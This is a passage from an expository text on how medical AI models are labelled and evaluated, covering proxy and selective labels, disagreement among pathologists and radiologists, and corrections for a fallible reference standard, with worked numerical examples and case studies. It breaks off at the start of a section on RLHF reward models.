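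For some diseases, any of several tests could supply the label. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) distinguishes what a heart attack is physiologically from the recorded variable that a model predicts. A heart attack is a blockage in the arteries that feed the heart, but a hospital's records contain only indirect signs of it, such as raised troponin in the blood or a particular change in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity.

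*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; journal version 2022) explains why these signs cannot establish that an artery is blocked. Troponin comes from heart muscle, so finding it in the blood means that muscle cells have died, but something other than a blockage may have killed them. No test available in an emergency department can diagnose the blockage itself. A cardiologist has to put an instrument into the arteries, inject dye and take X-rays. This procedure can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so a hospital could not give it to everyone who arrives with nausea, even with unlimited money.

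Labels from a stronger test can also help a model learn to find signs that no reader sees. In *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (2025), Poterucha, Jing and colleagues trained a model called EchoNext on ECGs labelled with the results of the same patients' echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. On 3,200 ECGs, the model was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for cardiologists reading the same ECGs. A panel of cardiologists could not have supplied equally good labels from the ECGs alone.

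### Why biopsy does not settle the matter

A biopsy result is a pathologist's reading of a slide, though developers often treat it as definitive. Montagnon and colleagues add that the sample may not represent the whole lesion. Pathologists disagree about skin lesions, as they do about breast tissue. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* reports that eight pathologists agreed completely on only 424 of 792 suspected melanomas.

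The standard can also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists re-read skin lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called moles, although the earlier pathologists had already considered those moles abnormal. Ordinary inconsistency may explain some of these changes, but the review cites them as evidence that the definition of melanoma has widened.

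Adamson and Welch argued in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) that cancer has no gold standard. Their reason, quoted in Healthcare IT News, is that doctors care about a process over time, namely whether a tumour is "destined to cause symptoms" or death, whereas a pathologist sees the tissue at one moment. Some abnormalities meet the pathologist's definition of cancer but would never have harmed the patient, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. As *Lost in digitization* explains, this differs from a false positive because further investigation would only confirm that the tissue meets the criteria.

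Adamson and Welch fear that AI will make overdiagnosis worse. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they reason that models will find subtler abnormalities on mammograms, leading to more biopsies. Pathologists will then have to judge subtler changes in the tissue and will call some harmless ones cancer. Cheap, fast image analysis may also encourage doctors to order more tests, according to Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*. In a passage quoted by Health Imaging, Adamson and Welch write that the models' diagnoses will be more consistent than people's but not necessarily closer to the truth.

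They propose that a diverse panel of pathologists read every training biopsy and classify it as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Doctors could consider gentler treatment for disputed lesions, and researchers could follow these lesions to learn how they behave.

The prediction about overdiagnosis depends on how hospitals use the models, since a hospital could set a high cut-off and use the same model to avoid biopsies. The three categories also solve only part of the problem, because they record whether pathologists agree about the tissue, and a whole panel can agree that a lesion is cancer when it would never have grown. The disputed category also grows with the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently recognises a certain cancer 95% of the time, three will be unanimous on 86% of such cancers and eight on only 66%.

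Katz, O’Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, reply that labels should group lesions by how doctors manage them. Their scheme for suspected melanomas has five classes, each with a suggested treatment, from no further treatment to removal with a margin of more than 10 mm. At least five pathologists classified each of 217 lesions. Their answers matched the majority 89% of the time for the mildest class but 51% for the next class, which includes moderately abnormal moles and calls for a narrow excision. Grouping by treatment therefore did not remove the disagreement about borderline lesions. The pathologists were also least confident about that second class, so asking them how sure they are would be an easy way to mark doubtful labels.

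Another reply is to label cancer subtypes separately. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* notes that some tools for predicting breast cancer risk use a single label for invasive cancer and DCIS, an early form that sometimes never spreads. Such tools will probably maintain or raise the present rate of overdiagnosis, and the article recommends predicting each subtype separately. That would help a doctor who would treat the two differently, but it would not show which cases of DCIS will progress.

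### Results exist only for the patients somebody chose to test

Suppose, with the same numbers as in the running example, that a dermatologist examines 1,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas. She finds 170 suspicious and biopsies them, and an infallible pathologist finds melanoma in 80. She does not biopsy the other 830, which include the remaining 20 melanomas.

A developer now wants to train a model on photographs of these moles. For simplicity, suppose all the photographs look alike, and that the dermatologist chose which moles to biopsy by touching them and asking whether they had changed. If the developer uses only the biopsied moles, the model learns that a mole like this has a 47% chance of being melanoma (80 of 170). If the developer also includes the unbiopsied moles and labels them all harmless, the model learns 8% (80 of 1,000). The true figure is 10%, so both models are wrong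 even though every biopsy result is correct.

If the photographs do differ, the model can also inherit the dermatologist's blind spots. Suppose the 20 missed melanomas are all pale, and she never biopsies pale ones. The first dataset then contains no pale melanomas, while the second contains 20 labelled "harmless", and a model trained on the second learns to give pale melanomas that label.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Collecting more biopsies in the same way does not solve it. A hospital could biopsy some unsuspicious moles at random, but it would need to biopsy many, and few patients would agree. If it biopsied 83 of the 830, it would expect to find two melanomas and would have about a one in eight chance of finding none.

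The same gap affects EchoNext, because doctors had chosen which patients to send for an ultrasound. Its developers ran it on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had one. Only a little over half of those it flagged as high risk had an ultrasound within the next year, and about three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease. The flagged patients who weren't scanned might have been healthier, since their doctors had seen no reason to scan them.

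### Heart attacks among patients nobody tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced this problem with 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Doctors had tested for a blockage in only 2.9% of visits, by looking inside the arteries or by giving a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had treatment to open or bypass an artery. The researchers counted those patients as positive, so their label for a blockage was a doctor's decision to treat one.

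They trained a model to predict this label from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. They could check its predictions directly among patients who were tested. In the tenth of these patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. They estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, so doctors were testing many patients who were unlikely to benefit.

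The model also predicted high risk for many patients whom doctors had not tested. Its predictions implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk untested patients in the data held back for checking, where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. The doctors had seen how the patients looked, heard what they said and often had an ECG, but the model had none of this information. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients. The model had made the same mistake as the one trained only on biopsied moles.

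The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage or heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days, rather than assigning those patients test results. Such events followed 1.1% of untested visits overall, and 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk, which was only 0.15% of the untested. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%.

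Among high-risk untested patients who had not even had an ECG, 4.3% suffered one of these events, still more than twice the threshold. Doctors who had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The researchers also used a natural experiment, in which some shifts of emergency staff tested more patients than others but saw similar patients. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. Among those with the highest predicted risk, it lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This is the strongest evidence that doctors were missing treatable patients, because it doesn't depend on the doctors' opinions or the model's accuracy.

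The outcomes let the researchers judge groups of untested patients, but they do not provide a label for each one. A patient can die of something else or survive an untreated blockage, so the outcome does not show whether that patient had one. The experiment also does not cover patients whom no shift would have tested. The estimated number of patients who should have been tested but were not ranged from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number tested, depending on the assumptions.

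### Follow-up and death

If later illness is the label, nobody has to recognise the disease when the data is collected. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026), Thapa and colleagues trained a model called SleepFM on recordings of people's brain waves, heartbeat and breathing during sleep. SleepFM used a single night's recording to predict 130 later conditions fairly well, including dementia and heart attack. Sleep specialists could not have supplied these labels by examining the recordings. But the labels for most of the conditions came from diagnostic codes in medical records, so they still depended on a doctor noticing the illness and recording it.

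Follow-up often depends on the result of a patient's first test. Montagnon and colleagues point out that patients with a positive finding may have surgery, which provides tissue, while those with a negative finding only have another scan later. Outcomes can also be missed when patients move away or go to another hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see most heart problems only if the patient returned to the same group of hospitals, so the rates they report may be too low. For deaths, they used national Social Security records, which avoid this gap.

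Treatment causes a deeper problem because it changes the outcome used as the label. Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of untreated patients and 5% of those who get antibiotics. In the running example, the reader finds 80 cases, and 4 of those patients die despite treatment. Of the 20 she misses, who go untreated, 4 die. If the cases she finds look different on the film from the ones she misses, a model trained to predict death gives the found cases a risk of 5% and the missed cases a risk of 20%. A hospital that reserved antibiotics for patients with a risk above 10% would withhold them from the 80 patients they had been helping.

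*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on real patients' records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients had died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them more intensive care. The deaths were recorded correctly, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma.

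For the same reason, follow-up cannot easily supply the label that Adamson and Welch would want. Once a surgeon has removed a small cancer, nobody can find out whether it would have caused symptoms. Patients who wait rather than have surgery provide some evidence, but they and their doctors probably chose to wait because the cancer looked mild.

### When cost stands in for illness

A hospital that wants to offer extra help to its sickest patients needs a measure of sickness. Its billing system already records the cost of each patient's care, which is usually higher for sicker patients. If the hospital uses cost as its measure, cost is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the target condition.

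Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that used cost in this way. By industry estimates, American health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million people a year. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Near the cut-off for automatic referral to the extra help, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be referred, the Black share of those referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

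The program predicted costs well for both groups, so a developer who checked it only against its own label would have found little wrong. But the American health care system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient. In a comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower costs to systemic racism that had impeded Black patients' access to treatment. Care that patients never received didn't appear in the billing data, so people with poor access to care looked healthy.

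The researchers then trained models on different labels using the same kind of patient data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. These improvements did not require changing the training algorithm.

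Chronic conditions are still a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that nobody has diagnosed. The new label therefore probably underestimates illness in the same people whom the cost label disadvantaged, though apparently by much less. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients by signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. Such measurements depend less on how a doctor codes a visit, though someone still has to take them.

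### Pain as the patient reports it

No scan measures pain, so the patient's own account is the best evidence of it. In American studies of knee arthritis, Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays a radiologist has given the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade leaves out.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a network on knee X-rays, using patients' reported pain as the label instead of radiologists' grades. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and White patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education,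 and depended on a diverse set of patients in the training data.

The X-rays probably contained signs related to pain that the standard grade does not count. A panel of radiologists applying the standard scale would therefore have missed them, however carefully it settled disputes.

The study does not identify those signs or prove that they cause the pain. Networks can often predict a patient's race from an X-ray, so a network could in principle narrow a racial gap just by predicting more pain for Black patients. One way to rule this out is to compare the more painful and less painful knees of the same person. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still matter. A model that predicts pain also does not show who would benefit from a new knee. Finding that out would take a trial, or at least records of how patients fared after surgery.

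Patients' pain scores also contain errors. Two people with the same pain may choose different numbers, and one person may choose a higher number after a bad night. But a radiologist who disagrees with a patient's pain score has no better evidence about how much the knee hurts. The radiologist's reading would be the better label for structural damage to the joint.

### When a clinician's judgement is still the best label

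Some questions are about what a trained person can see. If a doctor wants to know whether a feeding tube has ended up in a patient's lung, a radiologist's reading of today's X-ray is a better label than whether the patient survives the month. Gonzalez and colleagues make a similar distinction for tissue slides. Models can extract information from a slide that no pathologist can see, and this information can help predict survival when follow-up data are used as labels. For diagnosis, which rests on criteria that pathologists wrote for features they can see, Gonzalez and colleagues recommend a consensus or the opinion of pathologists with relevant expertise.

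A clinician's judgement is also hard to replace when the diagnosis has no separate test, as with depression. A patient questionnaire can supplement an interview, but a clinician still has to consider whether grief, another illness or a drug explains the symptoms better.

In other cases a better test exists but is too dangerous or expensive to use on everyone, and doctors order it so selectively that its results would mislead a model. A developer may then do better with readers' labels for all the patients, plus the better test for a random sample. In the running example, she could arrange CT scans for 100 of the 170 patients whose films the reader called positive and 100 of the other 830. If the scans were perfect, she would expect to confirm pneumonia in about 47 of the first 100 and find two or three missed cases in the second 100. She could then scale these results up to all 1,000 patients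 to estimate roughly how many cases the reader misses. Two or three cases are too few to show whether the missed pneumonias tend to be behind the heart, so she should use most of any further scans on patients whose films the reader called negative.

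## How can accuracy be measured against a fallible reference?

A developer who tests a model can count only the cases that somebody labelled positive, and these may not be the patients who have the disease. If some labels are wrong, a good model can score poorly and a mediocre one can score perfectly.

### Three candidates and one set of labels

Suppose a hospital tests three candidates on the 1,000 films, with the first reader's labels as the reference. One candidate is a perfect model, which labels as positive exactly the 100 patients with pneumonia. Another is the second reader, who is as skilled as the first and makes mistakes independently of her. The last is a model that agrees with the first reader on every film.

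| Candidate | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 47% | 97.6% | 89% | 100% |
| Second reader | 43% | 88% | 81% | 89% |
| Copy of the first reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The perfect model's measured sensitivity is low because 90 of the first reader's 170 positive labels are false alarms. The model correctly labels those 90 films negative, but each is scored as a miss. The 20 pneumonias that she overlooked and the model finds are scored as false alarms. The copy repeats all 110 of her mistakes, and each is scored as correct.

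Nobody can beat the first reader on this test because she would score 100% against her own labels. A claim that a model beats doctors therefore usually means that it matched the reference more often than some other doctors did. The copy beats the second reader by 100% to 81%, although both are right about 89% of the patients. If the copy changed 50 of the first reader's correct answers to wrong ones, it would be right about only 84% of the patients but would still beat the second reader, with a score of 95%. The perfect model also beats the second reader, by 89% to 81%, so a win over doctors could mean that the model is better than they are or just that it resembles the person who wrote the labels.

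A model often has this advantage because its developer takes the training and test labels from the same people. An outside doctor has had no chance to learn those people's habits.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used a fairer design. Three dermatologists had diagnosed each patient from photographs. Dolphin and Knowles left out each dermatologist in turn, combined the other two's diagnoses into a reference, and scored both the one left out and the AI models against it. The dermatologists' first choice matched the reference 28.6% of the time, and the best model's 29.1%. Under a looser criterion, where any suggested diagnosis could match either of the other two dermatologists' lists, the dermatologists led by 74.4% to 68.4%.

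The matches were rare partly because the study used only 78 patients, who were harder to diagnose than most in the collection. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the AI companies' most expensive models. The design removes the unfair advantage, but it still measures agreement, so a dermatologist who recognised a rare disease that both colleagues had missed would lose a point.

*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) recommends that researchers report agreement instead of accuracy, sensitivity or specificity when the comparison doesn't meet the field's requirements for a reference standard. By that rule, the copy would have 100% agreement with one reader, which is a weaker claim than 100% accuracy.

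### Correcting for known error rates

If the hospital knows how often the reader errs, it can correct some of its figures. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for prevalence in 1978:

true prevalence = (share labelled positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first reader labelled 17% of the films positive, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 10%, which is the true share of positive films.

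The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The hospital would estimate a prevalence of 16% if it believed her specificity was 95%, and −5% if it believed her specificity was 80%. Specificity matters so much here because most patients are healthy. Error rates measured at another hospital, or on unusually clear films, may not apply.

Similar reasoning can correct a candidate's score if the candidate's mistakes are independent of the first reader's. The second reader called 170 films positive, and the first reader had labelled 73 of them positive. If all 170 patients were healthy, she would have labelled about 17 of them positive. Each patient with pneumonia raises the expected number by 0.7, the difference between her 80% sensitivity and her 10% false alarm rate. So (73 − 17) / 0.7 = 80 of the 170 have pneumonia. The second reader therefore found 80 of the 100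 cases, which matches his true sensitivity of 80%. For the perfect model, the same calculation gives (80 − 10) / 0.7 = 100 cases, which is also correct.

For the copy, the correction gives (170 − 17) / 0.7 = 219 cases of pneumonia among 170 films. This is impossible, so the two readers' mistakes cannot be independent. A smaller overlap between their mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose the readers share 18 false alarms instead of the 9 expected by chance, and 6 misses instead of 4. Both then call the same 84 films positive, and the second reader's corrected sensitivity is 96%, which is plausible but 16 percentage points too high.

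A model trained on a reader's labels is likely to share some of her mistakes. Correcting for errors in the reference is therefore least reliable when the model is tested against the same reader's labels, as developers most often do.

### Estimating the error rates without a perfect test

The hospital has no perfect test to measure the error rates against. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate them without one. Their method, as Gutierrez and Papa summarise it, applies two tests to populations with different rates of the disease and estimates the performance of both tests together.

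Suppose the same two readers also label 1,000 films from a second hospital, where half the patients have pneumonia.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers positive | 73 | 325 |
| Only the first reader positive | 97 | 125 |
| Only the second reader positive | 97 | 125 |
| Both readers negative | 733 | 425 |

Each hospital supplies three independent counts. That makes six counts for six unknowns, which are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the two prevalences. The only solution in which the readers are right more often than wrong gives both of them a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the hospitals a prevalence of 10% and 50%. (The Dawid–Skene method gets its extra counts from a third reader instead of a second hospital.)

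The method assumes that the prevalences differ, that each reader has the same error rates at both hospitals, and that the readers' mistakes are independent. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine because a hospital with more pneumonia may also have sicker patients, whose pneumonia is easier to see.

Correlated mistakes do more harm because they make both readers look more accurate than they are. Readers who make identical mistakes appear perfect, as they do with the Dawid–Skene method. Suppose that when one reader misses a pneumonia, the other misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%, and that half of each reader's false alarms are shared by the other. The method then estimates a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for both readers, and a prevalence of 14% at the first hospital. Nothing in the data reveals the error, because six unknowns can fit these six counts exactly.

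A statistician can add unknowns to represent the shared mistakes, but then there are more unknowns than counts, so she needs more tests, data from more hospitals or outside information. A test that fails for different reasons helps more than another test of the same kind. For example, a blood test for infection and an X-ray reading are less likely to share mistakes than two readings of the same X-ray.

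### Who sees what, and which cases get a second look

A study's design can also inflate the agreement between the model and the reference. Suppose the reference reader sees the model's answer before she writes her own, and that the model is as good as the second reader. Working alone, she would disagree with it on 194 films. If she adopts the model's answer on half of those, the model's measured accuracy rises from 80.6% to 90.3%, although its answers have not changed. Hiding the model's output from whoever provides the reference prevents this.

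Having an expert re-examine only the films on which the model and the reader disagree saves time, but it can inflate measured accuracy in a less obvious way. The model was right about 97 of the 194 disputed films, so a perfect expert would again raise its measured accuracy to 90.3%, although its true accuracy is 89%. The difference comes from the 13 films that the model and the reader both got wrong. The expert doesn't re-examine these, so they count as correct. The copy never disagrees with the reader, so its score stays at 100%.

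*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used about 25,000 images to compare a Google algorithm with the 13 people who grade photographs for Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States reviewed the images on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed, if either had graded the retinopathy as moderate or worse. They also reviewed a random 5% of the images on which the two agreed. For the other agreed images, the shared grade served as the reference.

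On this basis, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% for moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 73.4% for the graders. But in the random sample of images on which the algorithm and the graders agreed, the specialists accepted only 96.2% of the grades. When the researchers assumed the same pattern among the agreed images that nobody had checked, their estimates fell.

| Moderate or worse retinopathy | Algorithm | Graders |
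|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, agreed grades taken as correct | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity, agreed grades taken as correct | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93.4% | 95.9% |

An error rate below 4% can reduce sensitivity by more than ten percentage points because healthy eyes greatly outnumber diseased ones. If a programme finds disease in 1,000 of 10,000 images, and an expert would find it in 2% of the other 9,000, everyone has missed another 180 cases.

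The algorithm's lead over the graders remained, growing slightly from 23 to 25 percentage points, because the shared misses count against both. The design therefore gave a fair idea of which was more sensitive but overstated the sensitivity of both. The paper's abstract gives only the higher sensitivity figures.

The adjusted figures are uncertain too. Many of the disputed images were ambiguous, and the specialists tended to choose the more serious grade because this was a screening programme. If they did the same with the agreed images, some of the extra cases may reflect the specialists' lower threshold rather than overlooked lesions. The study also left out more than 4,500 images that the algorithm or the grader had found too poor to grade, and the researchers say this may have made the algorithm look better.

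### When the reference panel is split

If several experts provide the reference, a test can treat a narrow majority the same as a unanimous verdict. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare such a test to tossing a biased coin. They assume that if three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, a sixth would see one with a probability of 0.6. The sixth radiologist's expected accuracy on such films is then 60%, however skilled she is.

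On 100 films that divide experts in this way, the radiologist has about one chance in 60,000 of matching the majority at least 80 times. If nine radiologists in ten would agree about each film, her chance is 99%. Someone who guesses yes or no at random can expect to match the majority on 50 films in either set. Matching the majority is therefore a clear sign of expertise on films that experts agree about, but it reveals hardly any expertise on films that divide them.

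Elangovan and colleagues checked this on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference for 500 X-rays, and three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models were tested against it on nine findings. When the five were unanimous, the three radiologists agreed with them 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, agreement fell to 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

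The comparison with the models also changed. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that match the reference. For support devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous X-rays, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the X-rays with a three-to-two split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models scored about 0.76. The models' scores had barely changed, and they overtook the radiologists only where the reference was nearly arbitrary. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported expert-level performance on CheXpert because a model scored 0.60 across five findings and radiologists scored 0.62. Such averages can hide a large gap on the X-rays where the reference is clear.

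F1 depends heavily on how common a finding is. A doctor who matches the majority on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases gets an F1 of 0.90 if half the cases are positive, 0.64 if one in ten is, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. A low F1 on a rare finding may therefore be a poor measure of the doctor's skill.

They advise reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement. This takes little effort and would have exposed the gap on support devices. But their model defines the majority answer as correct, and unanimous experts can be wrong. If all five radiologists overlook pneumonia behind the heart, those films are counted as unanimous, and a model that also misses the pneumonia would be scored as correct.

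Elangovan and colleagues cite a study by Stutz and colleagues which found that ignoring experts' uncertainty makes estimates of models' performance in dermatology too optimistic. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025), experts' uncertainty also affected which model scored highest. Lionetti and colleagues replaced majority labels with soft labels based on the experts' votes, then calculated a soft version of the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

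Suppose five readers all call film A positive, three of them call film B positive, and none calls film C positive. By majority vote, A and B are positive and C is negative. One model ranks the films A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Both get an ordinary AUC of 1. The soft version of AUC counts film B as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative, and compares every positive part with every negative part. The first model scores 0.89 and the second 0.71. The first model's ranking is the best possible, but its score can't reach 1 because film B's positive part is also compared with its own negative part, and no model can rank a film above itself.

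Lionetti and colleagues tested four image networks on nine tasks with chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Soft scores were generally lower and closer together, and on several tasks the leading network changed. R², which measures how closely the two kinds of AUC tracked each other and is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.98 for lung scarring to 0.47 for pneumothorax in the same collection of X-rays. Each value is a rough guide because it rests on only four networks. When the researchers resampled the experts' votes, the soft measures gave more stable rankings.

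A more stable ranking can still be wrong, because the share of positive votes can differ from the probability of disease. A model scored against vote shares does best by predicting how radiologists will vote, including their false alarms. Lionetti and colleagues point out that their formulas accept probabilities from any source, so a developer could instead use probabilities that account for each radiologist's error rates.

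### Five tools at one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied what happened when buyers tried to rely on published accuracy figures. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where they observed 31 meetings about AI tools and interviewed the managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists. The department tested five tools on its own patients, and none met expectations, although the reported performance of all five had been high.

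The table gives the performance the developers reported. The figures are AUCs, except those for the brain tumour tool, which measure how much its outlines overlapped with the experts'.

| Tool | Reported performance | Developers' reference | Hospital's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
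| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, with revisions by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

The managers first blamed the tools. One said the brain tumour tool's outline included half the scalp, which disagreement among experts could not excuse. But when they projected one of their own reference outlines, they found patchy areas and could not agree on how they would have drawn the tumour. Several outlining methods were in use, and each gave a different result. The radiologists who assessed bone age realised they did not know how consistent they were with one another or with themselves.

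The poor results therefore do not prove that the published figures were wrong. The hospital had tested the tools both on different patients and against a different reference, and for the two breast tools its reference was weaker than the developers'. A mammography tool trained on biopsy results might disagree with a radiologist because the tool was right. One manager reported many cases in which the model was wrong and many others in which the radiologist was.

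They also found that some of the studies had tested radiologists under artificial conditions. In the mammography study, the readers did not look at each patient's earlier images, so that they and the model would have the same information. Radiologists regard skipping those images as malpractice, so the model's better performance in the study is little evidence that it would outperform radiologists at work.

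The department went ahead with three tools and left the two breast tools in doubt, without a clear measure of any tool's accuracy. The managers considered how much harm a mistake would do. The chest tool only put urgent patients first in the queue, and a radiologist would still read every film. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would improve on it. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but it relies on the managers' belief that the tools' mistakes would be mostly harmless, which the pilot studies had not tested.

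### Microsoft's claim about difficult cases

A more recent study, published in *Science* in October 2026, measured accuracy against a better reference than most. It tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which language models play a panel of doctors who ask about a patient step by step, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the system was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for general practitioners and internists.

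Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a company post about an earlier stage of the work, describes the test as 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons aloud about a real patient before colleagues reveal the diagnosis. The published diagnosis, which served as the correct answer, usually rests on a biopsy, a culture, a genetic test or an autopsy, so matching it meant more than agreeing with someone's reading of the same evidence. A few of these diagnoses may be wrong, but such errors could hardly account for a gap of 47 percentage points.

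The study's weaker points are its choice of cases and opponents. Editors pick unusual cases with a definite answer, while many real patients have something common or never get a firm diagnosis. A test without healthy patients cannot measure false alarms, and it rewards a system for suspecting rare diseases. The case reports may also make the task easier, because their writers already knew the answer and chose which details to include. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) stresses that the study used simulations, not real consultations.

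The doctors worked alone with reference materials. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, notes that the study did not test the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases. The language model GPT-5 also scored 78.9% with a short prompt and no panel, so the new system itself added about four percentage points of accuracy. It also made testing cheaper.

*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system also beat physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions. These cases are closer to ordinary practice, but their reference answers are probably less reliable. If the answers came from the diagnoses in hospital records, they include any errors of judgement and coding in those records.

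Microsoft plans to try the system next on consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their normal care, and to compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The cases will be realistic, but the doctors' decisions are a weaker reference. If the system and a doctor disagree, the comparison alone will not show which was right, so the researchers will need later tests or follow-up to find out.

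### What authors should report

STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which many medical journals ask authors to follow. Under the 2015 version, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and, if there were alternatives, explain why they chose it. They should say whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the result of the test under study, how they handled unclear or missing results, and how much time passed between the test and the reference. They should also include the full table of test results against reference results.

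STARD-AI, published in 2025, keeps these items and adds or modifies 18 others for studies of AI. The additions cover the source of the data, how the researchers prepared and divided them, the AI system and its evaluation, and whether the system works equally well for different groups of patients.

A study can follow the whole checklist and still use one tired reader as its reference, because the checklist covers what a study reports, not how good its reference is. But complete reporting lets other people check the result. The Thai researchers described which images the specialists had reviewed and published the adjusted figures, so anyone can see how much the headline sensitivity depends on unchecked agreement. Publishing the full table of results is just as useful. With the four counts for the two readers in the running example (73, 97, 97 and 733) and an estimate of the first reader's error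 rates, anyone can recalculate the second reader's sensitivity and see how much it changes with other error rates.

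## Does the problem persist in language models trained and graded by people?

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can run to several paragraphs, and nobody can list every good answer in advance. Developers therefore ask people to judge the answers a language model writes. Those judgements train the model and often supply its test scores too, so these people do the same job as the reader who labels X-rays.

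### How a preference becomes a label

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. This step is ordinary supervised learning, with the raters' choices as labels. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

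The standard loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln[ 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ]

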